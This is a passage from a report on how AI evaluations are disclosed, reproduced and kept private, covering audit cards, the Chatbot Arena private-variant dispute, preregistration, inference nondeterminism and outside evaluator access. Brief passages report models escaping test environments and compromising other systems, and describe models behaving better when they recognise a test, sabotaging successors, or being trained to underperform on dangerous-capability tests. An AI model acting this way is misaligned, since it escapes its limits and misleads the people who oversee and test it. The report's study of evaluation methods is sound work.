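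Two people independently graded most of the tests, all three authors settled disagreements, and the companies had a chance to object. The results still depend partly on judgement, and three reports cannot represent the industry.

### Audit Cards, EvalCards and the Canadian guidance

STREAM barely covers the relationship between the tester and the developer. Staufer and colleagues address it in their proposed audit card, which can be a separate document or part of a system card. On the card, evaluators should justify their choices, state their assumptions and limitations, and report six features of the evaluation: who carried it out, what they tested, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how the process protected its integrity, and who reviewed it. Integrity here includes how the developer chose the evaluators and who paid them. Evaluators should also say when the findings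 will become out of date, for example after further training of the model.

Staufer and colleagues scored how much 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 disclosed about each feature of the evaluation, from 0 (nothing) to 2 (comprehensive information). The averages were 1.25 for what the evaluators tested and 1.15 for how they tested it, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for integrity. Only three reports included any information about integrity, mostly about contracts with the people who provided human baselines rather than with the evaluators. None stated when its findings would expire. Evaluators have little official reason to disclose more, since only 8 of 21 governance documents called for disclosures about integrity and only 2 for disclosures about access.

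*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025), which is separate from the similarly named Evaluation Cards project, focuses more on readers. It reviews 68 papers on evaluation reporting from 2018 to 2025 and sorts the problems into reproducibility, accessibility and accountability. It proposes a card meant to be easy to write, read and find, with a link to it wherever people download or use the model. Developers would also provide a form for challenging a claim, name the team responsible for answering, and publish response deadlines. None of the other proposals gives readers such a clear way to act on a flaw they find.

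The short card lists the input types, output types and languages that the developer tested, then each benchmark with its metric, score and prompting method. Dhar and colleagues used published information to fill one in for Qwen3-4B-Base, an open-weight model from Alibaba. They entered "N.A" as the metric for 6 of the 11 benchmarks and in every space for safety tests, so a reader can see these gaps at a glance. But the card has no columns for the number of items, the uncertainty or the computing budget, so even a complete card would leave out much of what STREAM requires.

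ISED's post is more general than these three proposals and adds advice about different audiences. It sets a minimum of five disclosures: the purpose of the test, the method, the version and settings of the model, the limits of the result including its uncertainty, and any conflicts of interest. It says evaluators should share more when the system could do more harm, and can give sensitive details to governments or the developer but not the public. The post favours report templates but warns that rigid ones could encourage gaming. MLex's *NIST seeks input on draft version of US AI documentation standards* (2026) reports that in July NIST published draft templates for documenting datasets and models consistently.

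### An audit of twelve benchmark papers

In May 2026, Moghadasi and Ghaderi reported an audit of how much of the necessary information benchmark designers already publish. The audit covered twelve well-known papers. Eight introduce benchmarks for agents, and four introduce static benchmarks, in which a model answers questions or writes short programs. Moghadasi and Ghaderi gave each paper a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 in each of up to five fields and averaged the scores.

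| Field | What it covers | Agent benchmarks | Static benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark identity | Version, subset and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness specification | Scaffold, tools, stopping rule and software environment | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Inference settings | Model, sampling method, attempts and date | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | Tokens, time or money | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Failure breakdown | Counts of each type of failure | 0.31 | 0.62 |
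| Mean | | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the eight agent papers disclosed inference cost (the cost of running the models on the tasks). None fully specified its harness either, mainly because the papers did not give a unique fingerprint for the software environment. They often gave a label instead, and the same label can later refer to different software. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found no false statements, and every zero they gave was for an omission.

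The gap between 0.38 and 0.66 is less certain than it looks. Moghadasi and Ghaderi think the harness field lowers the average for agent papers, but removing it would lower that average slightly, to 0.36. The marks for cost also look inconsistent. The paper on MBPP, a static benchmark of short programs, earned full marks for reporting the computing power and carbon emissions of training, whereas the SWE-bench paper reported training time and got zero. If MBPP also had zero for cost, the static average would fall to about 0.59. One auditor did all the scoring in a single pass, and for two of the agent papers worked only from the abstract and the instructions in the online code repository. The audit covers only the papers that introduced these benchmarks, and later reports of scores on them may disclose more.

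### Selective reporting

Developers can report results selectively even when they describe each test in full. McCaslin and colleagues mention developers who compare their model with a competitor's outdated scores, or who test a model only with its safeguards on, which can make it look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed them. The best-known dispute over selective reporting concerns Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which visitors enter a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes determine each model's rating, and on the usual scale, a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests.

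*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) studied data on 2 million Chatbot Arena contests and 243 models. It found that a few companies had tested many variants of their models privately and that the leaderboard did not require them to publish every score. Meta tested 27 private variants in a single month before it released Llama 4. Choosing the variant with the highest rating tends to overstate how good it is, an effect known as the winner's curse. If ten variants are equally good and each rating has a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating will on average be about 15 points too high. With 27 variants, it will be about 20 points too high.

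Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and applied to every developer. It also argued that luck matters much less than Singh and colleagues had suggested, because votes from new users gradually correct a model's rating after release. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as votes accumulate. An 11-point lead corresponds to winning about 51.6% of contests. Arena said the gains of over 100 points came from a simulation in which Singh and colleagues had chosen the amount of variation arbitrarily.

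Arena's argument answers the concern about luck well, provided that the version on the leaderboard keeps collecting votes. It does not address the concern that a developer could use private tests to find the variant that best suits Arena's voters, who may reward a chatty style that doesn't help with work. It also leaves the results of the other 26 variants undisclosed. The software developer Simon Willison criticised an earlier reply from Arena for not addressing this, and argued that leaving scores unpublished hides useful information about how well companies are doing.

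Some of the disagreement was about definitions. Arena disputed that open-source models made up 8.8% and said the share for open models was 40.9%. Singh and colleagues had counted fully open-source models (8.9% of the data) separately from models with only open weights (29.7%). Together these make up 38.6%, close to Arena's figure. Both sides also had an interest in the outcome. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this in the paper.

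Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score permanently, limit private variants to perhaps three at a time, show models to voters more evenly, remove open and proprietary models at equal rates, and list all removals. According to The Decoder, Arena said it was reviewing some of the recommendations. Its preliminary plans were to mark retired models and state that every developer may test several variants. If a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, Arena would call the released model's score "provisional" until it had 2,000 new votes. That label would warn readers that luck may have raised the score, but it would not apply to a developer with ten variants, and the scores of unreleased variants would stay private. The later conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* kept the finding about 27 private variants.

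### Preregistration

Researchers preregister a study by recording what they will test, how they will analyse it and what would change their conclusion before they see any results. This removes some opportunities for selective reporting. Suppose Model B beats Model A under only one of three rules for counting repeated attempts. If the tester chooses the rule after seeing the results, B's developer can ask for the one that favours B. A tester who registered a rule in advance would have to report the result under that rule, and could add the results under the other two as extra information.

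STREAM (McCaslin et al.) requires a developer to state what evidence would have changed its conclusion about risk. For full credit, the developer must also state whether it registered this publicly or with a credible third party. In a hypothetical example, a developer sends British and American government institutes a list of five conditions before testing and commits to assigning a higher risk level if at least three are met. One condition is that the model scores above the human expert average on at least two benchmarks.

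None of the three reports from spring 2025 went this far. OpenAI had set indicative thresholds internally. Anthropic had published a threshold for each benchmark but had not stated how the results would combine into a decision. Reed and colleagues accept that developers may have good reasons to weigh the evidence as a whole instead of following a formula. They recommend registering a set of results that would suggest a substantial increase in risk, while leaving the developer free to reinterpret them when new information emerges.

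Preregistration is weakest where developers can test in private first. A company can run a benchmark during training, see a good score, and then register the "planned" test. A third party can confirm when the test was registered, but not that the company had no earlier results. The plan must also cover everything the company intends to run. If a company tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena under different names, for example, it would need to list all 27 publicly so that readers could see which scores were never published. Strict plans can also make tests worse. A tester who finds halfway through that a prompt is confusing should fix it, then report the change and, if possible, the results from before and after.

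Preregistration is most useful when a score has a fixed consequence, as under the EU's reference-model rule, because the regulator can ask in advance which benchmark and settings will be used. It is less useful for exploratory tests.

### The cost of disclosure

One objection to all these requirements is that long reports take time to write and few people read them. Staufer and colleagues interviewed ten experts, who said that evaluators used such reports more than policymakers did. Policymakers have little time and often lack the technical background, so they tend to read for the general picture. Staufer and colleagues also concede that documentation could take time away from testing, especially at small organisations or shortly before a release.

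Disclosure can help people who never read it, as long as someone else does. Reed and colleagues compared three long documents against a checklist, and anyone can learn from their paper that Gemini 2.5 Pro matched or beat human experts on the tests. Regulators and journalists likewise rely on specialists to read company accounts.

Testers also already have much of the information by the time they have a score. McCaslin and colleagues found that a few sentences were enough for many of their criteria, and they provide a three-page template in which developers describe shared settings only once. Moghadasi and Ghaderi added about 30 lines to each of two open-source agents to save every run's settings to a file automatically. They expect the extra cost per result to be close to zero once such a tool is working. Recruiting experts for a baseline or checking a grader by hand is much more expensive,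 but that expense comes from testing well rather than from disclosure, and a developer that skips either step can say so in a sentence. STREAM accepts a reasoned explanation in place of a human baseline if the developer also offers another comparison.

Length is a more serious problem when it hides a detail that changes what a score means. OpenAI disclosed that o3 was tested on the single-answer version of the virology test, but readers who didn't know about the harder version had no reason to notice. Developers can help by stating the likely effect of such a choice. In the same report, OpenAI clearly explained that it had changed another test, ProtocolQA, from multiple-choice to open-ended questions to make it harder and more realistic.

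## Reproducibility: whether others get the same result

Full disclosure lets other people run a test again. Whether their result is consistent with the first depends partly on how much of the test they repeat. Someone who counts Model A's 272 passes again from the saved files repeats far less than someone who writes 400 new tasks.

### Repeatability, reproducibility and replicability

Scientists have used the words for these kinds of repetition in conflicting ways. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, awards badges to computing papers whose results other people have confirmed. ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* defines repeatability as researchers' ability to reliably repeat their own computation. ACM used to call a result "replicated" if another team obtained it with the original authors' materials, and "reproduced" if the team obtained it without them.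 ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) swapped the two words to match their use in other sciences. A computing paper from 2018 may therefore use "reproduced" where one from 2022 would use "replicated".

The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as getting consistent computational results from the same data, methods, code and conditions. It defines replicability as getting consistent results from separate studies of the same question, each with its own data. Its definition of reproducibility may be the source of the wording that the EU's Code of Practice shares with Paskov and colleagues.

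The National Academies and ACM now agree on what reproducibility means but still differ on replicability. The National Academies require new data, whereas ACM requires materials that the second team developed independently. If the second team writes its own harness but uses the original 400 coding tasks, its work doesn't fit either body's definition of either word, so stating exactly what the team reused is clearer.

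### Four ways to check a result

| Step | What the tester must publish | What success shows |
|---|---|---|
| Rescore the saved outputs | Every output, the grader, and the rule for combining the marks | The score follows from what the model produced |
| Rerun the same code | The tasks, harness, prompts, settings and exact model version, with a way to use the model | The score was not a one-off |
| Rebuild the test from its description | The tasks and a full account of the method | The score does not depend on a quirk of the original software |
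| Test the same claim with new items | A precise claim and the rules for choosing items | The claim holds beyond the original items |

Rescoring takes few resources because nobody has to run the model again. If the grader had wrongly failed twenty of Model B's programs, an outsider with the saved programs could find the error and correct the scores, putting B ahead of A. But the programs come from a single occasion, so rescoring cannot show that B would produce the same programs if it were run again.

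Researchers can also use saved outputs to answer questions that the original score did not address. Researchers from Princeton University checked full transcripts of simulated customer service for broken rules. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which an accuracy score would not have revealed.

A successful rerun makes it less likely that the score came from a copying error or an unusually lucky run. It also shows that the published materials are complete enough to use. However, a rerun repeats any bug in the harness, and ACM describes confirmation with the authors' own materials as weak, though an important first step.

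If a second team rebuilds the test and gets a similar score, the original score is unlikely to be the result of a bug in the harness. If the scores differ, either team may have made a mistake, or the test's description may have left out something important. Finding the cause can uncover a detail that nobody had thought to report.

Of the four steps, only testing the claim with new items counts as replication as the National Academies define it. Success makes it less likely that the original score came from memorised answers or from prompts that happened to suit the old items. Failure is harder to interpret, because the new items may be more difficult.

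### Harnesses and default settings

People who rebuild a test often fail to get the same score because small choices in the software change it. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) draws on three years of developing lm-eval, a popular harness for running such tests. One example is ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions that nearly all have four possible answers. In one format, the harness gives the model only the question and calculates which answer is the most probable continuation according to the model. In the other, it lists the answers with letters and compares the probability the model assigns to each letter. GPT-NeoX-20B, an early open model, could often pick the right answer in the first format but could not follow the lettered one. It scored 72.4% in the first and 26.5% in the second, which is close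 to guessing.

Other models did better with letters, so the format also affected comparisons between models. On the harder ARC-Challenge questions, Mistral-7B led Llama-2-7B by about 7 points in the first format and about 30 in the second. Biderman and colleagues also cite a comparison in which three versions of MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects, ranked models in different orders. An MMLU score also changes by several points depending on whether it is averaged over all questions or over subjects.

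Open Evals, a team at the AI company Hugging Face, warns that some chat models perform terribly if the harness leaves out the conversation format they expect or an opening instruction they need. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and a harness that fails to remove it may mark the wrong text. For most hosted models, outsiders also cannot get the likelihoods that both ARC formats depend on, so they have to ask the model to write an answer, which is a different test.

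Changing an agent's scaffold can affect its score more than changing its model. In SWE-bench Verified tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, the model Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% with a minimal scaffold and 34.9% with the R2E-Gym scaffold. DeepSWE-preview, which was trained with R2E-Gym, averaged 31.4% with the minimal scaffold and 34.4% with R2E-Gym. Devstral-2 therefore scored about twice as high as DeepSWE-preview with the minimal scaffold, but about the same with R2E-Gym.

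Unreported settings cause similar trouble. If a report on DeepSWE-preview with the minimal scaffold omitted the temperature, a second team that assumed it was zero would get a score about 11 points lower and might wrongly suspect the first team of exaggerating.

Biderman and colleagues recommend publishing the exact evaluation code, because even complete prompts leave many choices open. Many researchers now name the lm-eval task and software version they used, so others can start from the same code.

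### Rounding errors and batches

Even the same code with the same settings can produce different answers. At temperature zero, a model always picks the most likely next fragment of text, so its answer should never change. But computers round numbers, and the order of addition affects the rounding. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

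Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a blog post from September 2025, explains why the order changes on a hosted model. A server handles requests from many users in batches. The batch size affects how the software divides up its sums, so the same request can produce slightly different numbers at busy and quiet times. Most of these differences do not affect the text. But when two fragments are almost equally likely, a rounding error can change which one ranks first, and everything the model writes after that may differ.

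*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that 1,000 identical requests at temperature zero produced 80 different answers. Changing the software so that batch size no longer affected the model's arithmetic made all 1,000 answers identical. The change also slowed the software. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds instead of 26.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four small models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size to measure the effect on benchmark scores. With the number format that testers commonly use, one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation across the combinations of 9.15 points on AIME'24, a mathematics competition, and 1.04 on the larger MATH500 benchmark. AIME'24 has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. A more precise number format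 reduced the standard deviations to 0 and 0.12, but it needs twice as much memory and time.

These models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the effect on the largest models may differ. Averaging over more answers also reduces the variation. When the same reasoning model answered each AIME problem 16 times at a higher temperature, its average score had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across six combinations. With 64 answers to each problem, the standard deviation fell to 0.4 points.

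Agents can magnify small differences because each step depends on the previous ones. Bjarnason and colleagues found that two runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of the text and then followed different strategies.

Besides batch size, *Vosti* (2026) lists other parts of a server's operation that can change an answer, such as splitting up long prompts, reusing stored calculations, and drafting several fragments ahead before checking them. Removing such effects has usually slowed servers down. In a test described in *LLM-42* (2026), one request that needed exact repeatability cut the output of the whole batch by 56%. The paper suggests that this slowdown may be why people mostly remove these effects for debugging and verification.

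The extra time needed to make a model's outputs exactly repeatable is now falling. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a method that takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as normal for each fragment of text, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for existing methods. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) treats achieving exact repeatability as a solvable engineering problem, not as something fundamentally out of reach. Users of a hosted model still depend on the provider to offer exact repeatability.

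Exact repeatability makes a score easier to check but no more representative. In ten runs by Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE-preview's score with the minimal scaffold ranged from 28.8% to 32.4%. If they had fixed all the random choices and used a fully repeatable server, every rerun would have given the same score, and nobody could have told from the reruns whether it was high or low for that model and scaffold.

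### Models and websites that change

Providers update hosted models, sometimes without changing the name. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version added formatting marks around the code. The drop did not mean that GPT-4 had become worse at programming. A harness that removed the marks first would have given a different result.

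Developers eventually retire hosted models, and some never let outsiders use a model at all. Biderman and colleagues describe how the developers of the first Llama models had to copy the scores of Google's PaLM from its technical report because they could not run PaLM. Once a hosted model is gone, outsiders can carry out only one of the four steps, rescoring, and only if the tester published the outputs. The lm-eval harness can save the outputs automatically. A tester can also include a model with open weights in the comparison, since anyone who keeps a copy of the files can run it years later.

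An agent's score can also change because the websites or other outside tools it uses have changed, even when the model has not. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to websites lowered one leading agent's score on OSWorld by 28 points. A tester can save copies of the websites so that later runs use the same pages, but the test then no longer shows how an agent copes with change. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues recommend deliberately varying the test environment, for example by renaming fields in a database, and repeating tests at regular intervals.

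### Consistency and accuracy in agents

An earlier version of this study was the basis of the Princeton researchers' comment to NIST. The current version covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. It uses twelve metrics to measure four dimensions of reliability:

- consistency, or whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task
- robustness, or how well it copes with reworded instructions, faulty tools and changed data formats
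- predictability, or how well its stated confidence matches its success
- safety, or how often it breaks rules and how much harm this could do

Rabanser and colleagues gave the agents 165 tasks from GAIA, which involve browsing the web and handling files, and 26 simulated airline service tasks from τ-bench. Each agent attempted each task five times, at temperature zero if the model supported that setting.

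Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but consistency stayed low. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again, and the newest models were not reliably more consistent on both benchmarks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Overall reliability, which combines the first three dimensions, improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Newer models improved more clearly at judging their average chance of success and at following rules. The study used only one scaffold for each benchmark, so the same models might behave differently with other scaffolds.

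Rabanser and colleagues measure how consistent an agent's results are by calculating (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of attempts that succeed, and averaging this over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Readers were able to spot a mistake in this calculation in an earlier version of the paper because the formula was public.

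In the invented case with five attempts per task, Model A scores 1 for consistency. Model B scores 0.04 on each of the 140 tasks it solved in two of the five attempts, and 0.66 overall. An agent with a 64% chance of success on every task would have the same accuracy as Model B but a consistency of only about 0.08.

An average can hide unstable behaviour because gains on some tasks cancel out losses on others. Suppose B has a 40% chance of solving each of those 140 tasks on any attempt. Two runs of the whole benchmark would usually give totals within a few points of each other, yet on average B would succeed in one run and fail in the other on about 67 tasks. Someone who saw only the totals would think B was stable, even though a user who gave it the same repair twice might get different results.

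In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on the first of three runs of an expense-claim task and 0.10 on the last. A Gemini model scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70. A Doubao model scored 0.10 every time, so it was consistent but of little use. Readers therefore need to see both consistency and accuracy.

### How close is close enough

How closely two results should agree depends on what the second team repeated. If it runs the same grading program on the same saved answers, the counts should match exactly. For many repeated computations, the National Academies expect almost identical output, but that standard is too strict for most tests of hosted language models. In the tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, the standard deviation between runs was often about 1.5 points. With that much variation, two single runs of an unchanged agent would differ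 by more than 4 points about one time in 20.

secartifacts, a website with guidance for people who check the materials behind computer security papers, offers a rule of thumb. A result should generally count as reproduced if it is within 5% of the reported value. For Model A's 68%, that allows anything from 64.6% to 71.4%, and for B's 64%, anything from 60.8% to 67.2%. A rerun in which A scored 65% and B scored 67% would therefore reproduce both scores but reverse the ranking.

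Under ACM's guidance, results should agree within a tolerance that suits the type of experiment, and any differences should not change a paper's main claims. If the main claim is that A solves more of these tasks than B, the rerun contradicts it, although the gap is too small for either run to establish whether the claim is true.

A second team that uses new test items should usually try to reproduce the conclusion rather than the exact score, because the new items may be easier or harder. For example, when Recht and colleagues tested models on new ImageNet photographs they had collected, accuracy fell but the ranking of the models stayed much the same.

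If a safety rule takes effect when a model scores 25%, results of 10% and 14% lead to the same decision, while 24% and 26% lead to different ones, even though they are closer together. A team repeating the evaluation should therefore decide beforehand which differences would matter. The National Academies also point out that it may be better to ask how far one result replicates another than whether it does.

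### Reproducible mistakes and unrepeatable studies

Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions about current income tax, but the answer key uses last year's rates for 30 of them. A model that knows all the current rates scores 70%. Anyone who reruns the test on that model with the same files and a fully repeatable server also gets exactly 70%. The result is reproducible, but it is not a valid measure of how well the model knows current tax rules, because a model that knew only last year's rates could score higher.

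Something similar happened with τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors, including wrong answer keys, in the other 24. When they compared this subset with the full set, accuracy and predictability were both much higher on the subset. Predictability was higher because agents no longer looked overconfident when they were right and the key was wrong. Consistency did not reliably improve. Researchers would have been unlikely to find the errors from repeated runs alone, because an agent can fail a wrongly marked task every time.

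A study can also be valid but hard to repeat. Suppose the tax office with thirty-year-old software gives Model A to half its programmers, chosen at random, in the last three months before it replaces the software. The programmers with A complete a third more successful repairs than the others, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Nobody can run the study again, because the old software is gone and the developer has updated the model. The study is still good evidence that A helped in that office. Other people can recheck the records and compare the result with studies from other offices. The National Academies consider it often more useful to review all the evidence on a question than to focus on replicating individual studies.

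## Results that cannot be fully published

The tax office could at least show its records to other researchers. Testers of AI models often have good reasons to be less open.

Publishing test items lets other people look for faults in them, but the items may soon turn up in training data, and later scores would then partly measure memorization. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) cites an early example from programming contests, in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the website Codeforces and none of ten recent ones.

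Other details are dangerous in themselves. Researchers call true information an information hazard if it could help someone do harm. An exam question about growing a dangerous virus, printed with an expert's answer, teaches readers a little about how to do it, and the full record of a model breaking into a computer network is similarly instructive. A tester who publishes exactly how they got past a model's safeguards also shows everyone else how to do it. Withholding all such material can leave readers with very little information, as with Anthropic's private set of 33 questions on biological weapons. Anthropic could have described the skills that each question tested without printing the questions.

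Developers also have commercial secrets. Scores for a half-trained model show competitors how fast its developer is advancing, and records of how staff use AI in their research may show them what to copy. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of the most advanced developers, accepts that many details relevant to safety and security are "legitimately confidential". It adds that these details need expert interpretation, so most readers would gain little from the raw material.

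In the *Science* editorial *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz argues that the most important findings about advanced AI are also the hardest to verify. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had recently disclosed that research models had reached beyond their intended test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz credits the companies for reporting this, but points out that nobody outside them could have discovered, reproduced or verified what happened. Outsiders also cannot tell from the disclosures whether there were other incidents.

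### Private items with a public design

Truong and colleagues think that testers need not choose between a public benchmark and a private one, because a benchmark has two parts. Its content is the test material, including the questions, the answer key, the rule for matching an output to the key and the rule for combining marks into a score. Its design is the construct it should measure and the evidence that the scores measure it. They place five tests on a map with content on one axis and design on the other.

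| Test | Content | Design |
|---|---|---|
| HELM, Stanford University's collection of language model tests | Public, including prompts and model outputs | Public |
| SEAL, a set of leaderboards from the company Scale AI | Private | Mostly private |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors keep writing new prompts, but the scoring rule is public | Partly public |
| Face Recognition Vendor Test, run by NIST | Private, often even after the test is over | Partly public |
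| SAT, an American university admissions test | Private | Public |

They recommend keeping test content private and making the design public, and the SAT comes closest to this. Its owner, the College Board, keeps current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. An admissions officer can therefore judge what a score means without seeing the current questions. An open design lets readers examine the steps in Kane's chain of inferences that lead from the score to the construct and the decision. They still need the items to check the first step, because they can't find a wrong answer key without them.

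HELM publishes all its prompts and model outputs except some medical items, which it withholds to protect patients. Anyone can inspect the published material, but developers can also train their models on it. SEAL's items are hidden, which makes them much harder to train on, but Scale AI, which runs SEAL, also sells training data to developers. If that data resembles the tasks in its tests, its customers' models have an advantage that outsiders cannot measure.

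The argument for hiding content comes partly from economics. A developer that knows which tasks count can put all its effort into them. Truong and colleagues cite a 2018 paper in which Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer modelled an employer who rewards several kinds of work. The employer can sometimes get better results by announcing two possible sets of weights without revealing which will apply. A tester could do the same by telling developers that either Python or Java will make up three quarters of a benchmark. Training only for Python would then be risky, so a cautious developer would train for both. The result depends on the developer disliking risk and knowing better than the tester which language it could improve more easily. Truong and colleagues also acknowledge that openness can be the better policy if developers respond to a known test by actually making their models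 more capable.

Their division is hard to apply to scoring. They count the rule for combining marks as content and would keep it private, partly because Chatbot Arena's fixed, public formula gave developers something to optimise for. Yet they also want an open design to include an explanation of how testers derive the scores. This rule decides whether A or B comes first when each has five attempts, so readers cannot interpret the result without knowing it. A tester could reasonably keep the rule secret until the test is over, but has to publish it with the scores.

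Advocates of full openness and advocates of full secrecy both reject the compromise. The first group says that any hidden part can conceal bias and favours those with privileged access, and they would deal with contamination by continually adding new items. This is practical for tasks that are easy to write, such as arithmetic problems, but less so for laboratory questions that only a few specialists can produce. Advocates of full secrecy reply that models can memorise almost anything, and they treat reproducibility as secondary. A score from a test with a secret design may be free of contamination, but readers don't know what it measures.

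NIST has long run tests on hidden data. In its face recognition tests, any company could submit software, which NIST ran on photographs the company had never seen. NIST then published rankings and reports on errors and demographic bias. In July 2026 it introduced a blind-data programme for a wider range of AI, the AI Technology Evaluation. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reports that the programme will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. NIST sells neither models nor training data, so it does not have Scale AI's conflict of interest. How much readers can conclude from the grades will depend on how fully NIST describes what it is testing with the hidden data.

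### Partial release, delayed release and rotation

Testers can also publish some of the items, publish them later, or keep replacing them.

| Method | What it preserves | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Partial release | Secrecy of most items, while readers see what the tasks are like | Checks on the unpublished items |
| Delayed release | Secrecy while the scores are in use, and full checking afterwards | Checks before people act on the result |
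| Item rotation | Protection against leaks and memorisation | Simple comparison between rounds |

A small sample of items can reveal a common fault but can easily miss a rare one. Suppose a tester publishes 20 of the 400 coding tasks, chosen at random. If 64 of the 400 are faulty, which is about the share that OpenAI confirmed in SWE-bench Verified, the sample has a 97% chance of including at least one. If only eight are faulty, the chance is 34%. The sample is useless for this purpose if the tester picks the 20 best tasks, so the report should explain how the tester chose them. The published tasks may also help to detect contamination later. A new model that does far better on those 20 than on the other 380 was probably trained on them, but with so few tasks a small difference could be due to chance.

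With delayed release, the tester might retire the benchmark after a year and then publish every task and all the saved outputs. If a faulty grader had failed twenty of Model B's correct programs, readers could then find them, but a company that chose Model A because of the original scores would already have been using it for a year. To prove that nobody has changed the tasks in the meantime, the tester can publish a cryptographic hash of the files on the day of the test. A hash is a short code that anyone can recompute from the files, and it would be different if even one character had changed. Delay works better for commercial secrets than for information hazards, because instructions for making a weapon remain dangerous after a year, while last year's training method may be of little interest to a competitor.

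Rotation makes it harder to compare models tested at different times. Suppose the tester replaces 100 of the 400 tasks and then tests a new model, C, which solves 280 of the current 400. C scores 70%, compared with A's earlier 68%, but on the 300 tasks that both models attempted, C solved 200 and A solved 204. C's higher total therefore comes entirely from the new tasks, which may be easier. Keeping some shared tasks makes this check possible, but those tasks are the most likely to have leaked.

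Truong and colleagues consider some upkeep of hidden test items essential, because the items do not stay hidden without it. A pupil who takes the SAT remembers a few questions at most, but a hosted language model has to receive every question in full, and the company that runs it may keep a copy. Testers can write new items, generate variants automatically or limit how often they use each one. Scale AI also blocks models that may already have received its prompts.

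### Access for outside evaluators

When the public cannot see the evidence, an outside evaluator may be able to check it on the public's behalf. At the lowest level of access, the evaluator sends questions to the finished model, as any customer could. The developer can give more access by turning off safeguards, providing earlier versions of the model, or letting the evaluator study the model's internal workings (white-box access). An evaluator with access like an employee's can also read internal documents and question staff.

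Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing the final version of a model is not enough. Some of the worst failures may happen inside the company long before release, for example if a model sabotages its successor. Much of the risk also depends on how the company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which a test of the model alone cannot show. Finally, a model may recognise the test and behave better than usual. Apollo Research (2026) had already argued in a May paper that this last problem calls for white-box access. Apollo also says that testing final versions could not have caught incidents such as the one involving the AI company Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo sells and conducts evaluations, so it has an interest in deeper access, but its reasons apply whoever does the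 evaluating.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes confirmatory assessments from robustness assessments. In a confirmatory assessment, outsiders examine the developer's own tests, perhaps by repeating them, and judge whether the conclusions follow. Regrading Model A's 400 programs would be an example. In a robustness assessment, outsiders test the same safety claims with their own methods, such as by writing new tasks. Readers need to know which kind an evaluator did, because "independently assessed" could describe either.

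Readers also need to know how deeply an evaluator looked. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels for this purpose, from AAL-1, for audits of systems over a limited period, to AAL-4, for continuous verification that should hold up even if somebody tries to deceive the auditors. A label like this would show what kinds of problem the auditors had a chance of finding, without revealing the evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* finds that even the best current assessments fall short of the standards of more established industries, for instance in how much non-public information the auditors draw on.

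Evaluators also have material to keep private. To test a hosted model, they must send their test items to the developer's computers. A developer that kept the items could train its next model to do well on them or, in a test for dangerous abilities, to do badly. If the developer sent the model to the evaluator instead, it would risk losing its most valuable property. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods handle this conflict poorly and protect evaluators least. It explores solutions based on hardware and cryptography. With suitable hardware, the test could run in a sealed part of a computer that neither side can read, and only the agreed results would come out. Cryptographic methods let a computer work on data that stay encrypted, but they are still very slow for large models. More access also creates more opportunities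 for theft, which RUSI (2026), a British defence and security institute, treats as a central challenge for third-party evaluation.

### Embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

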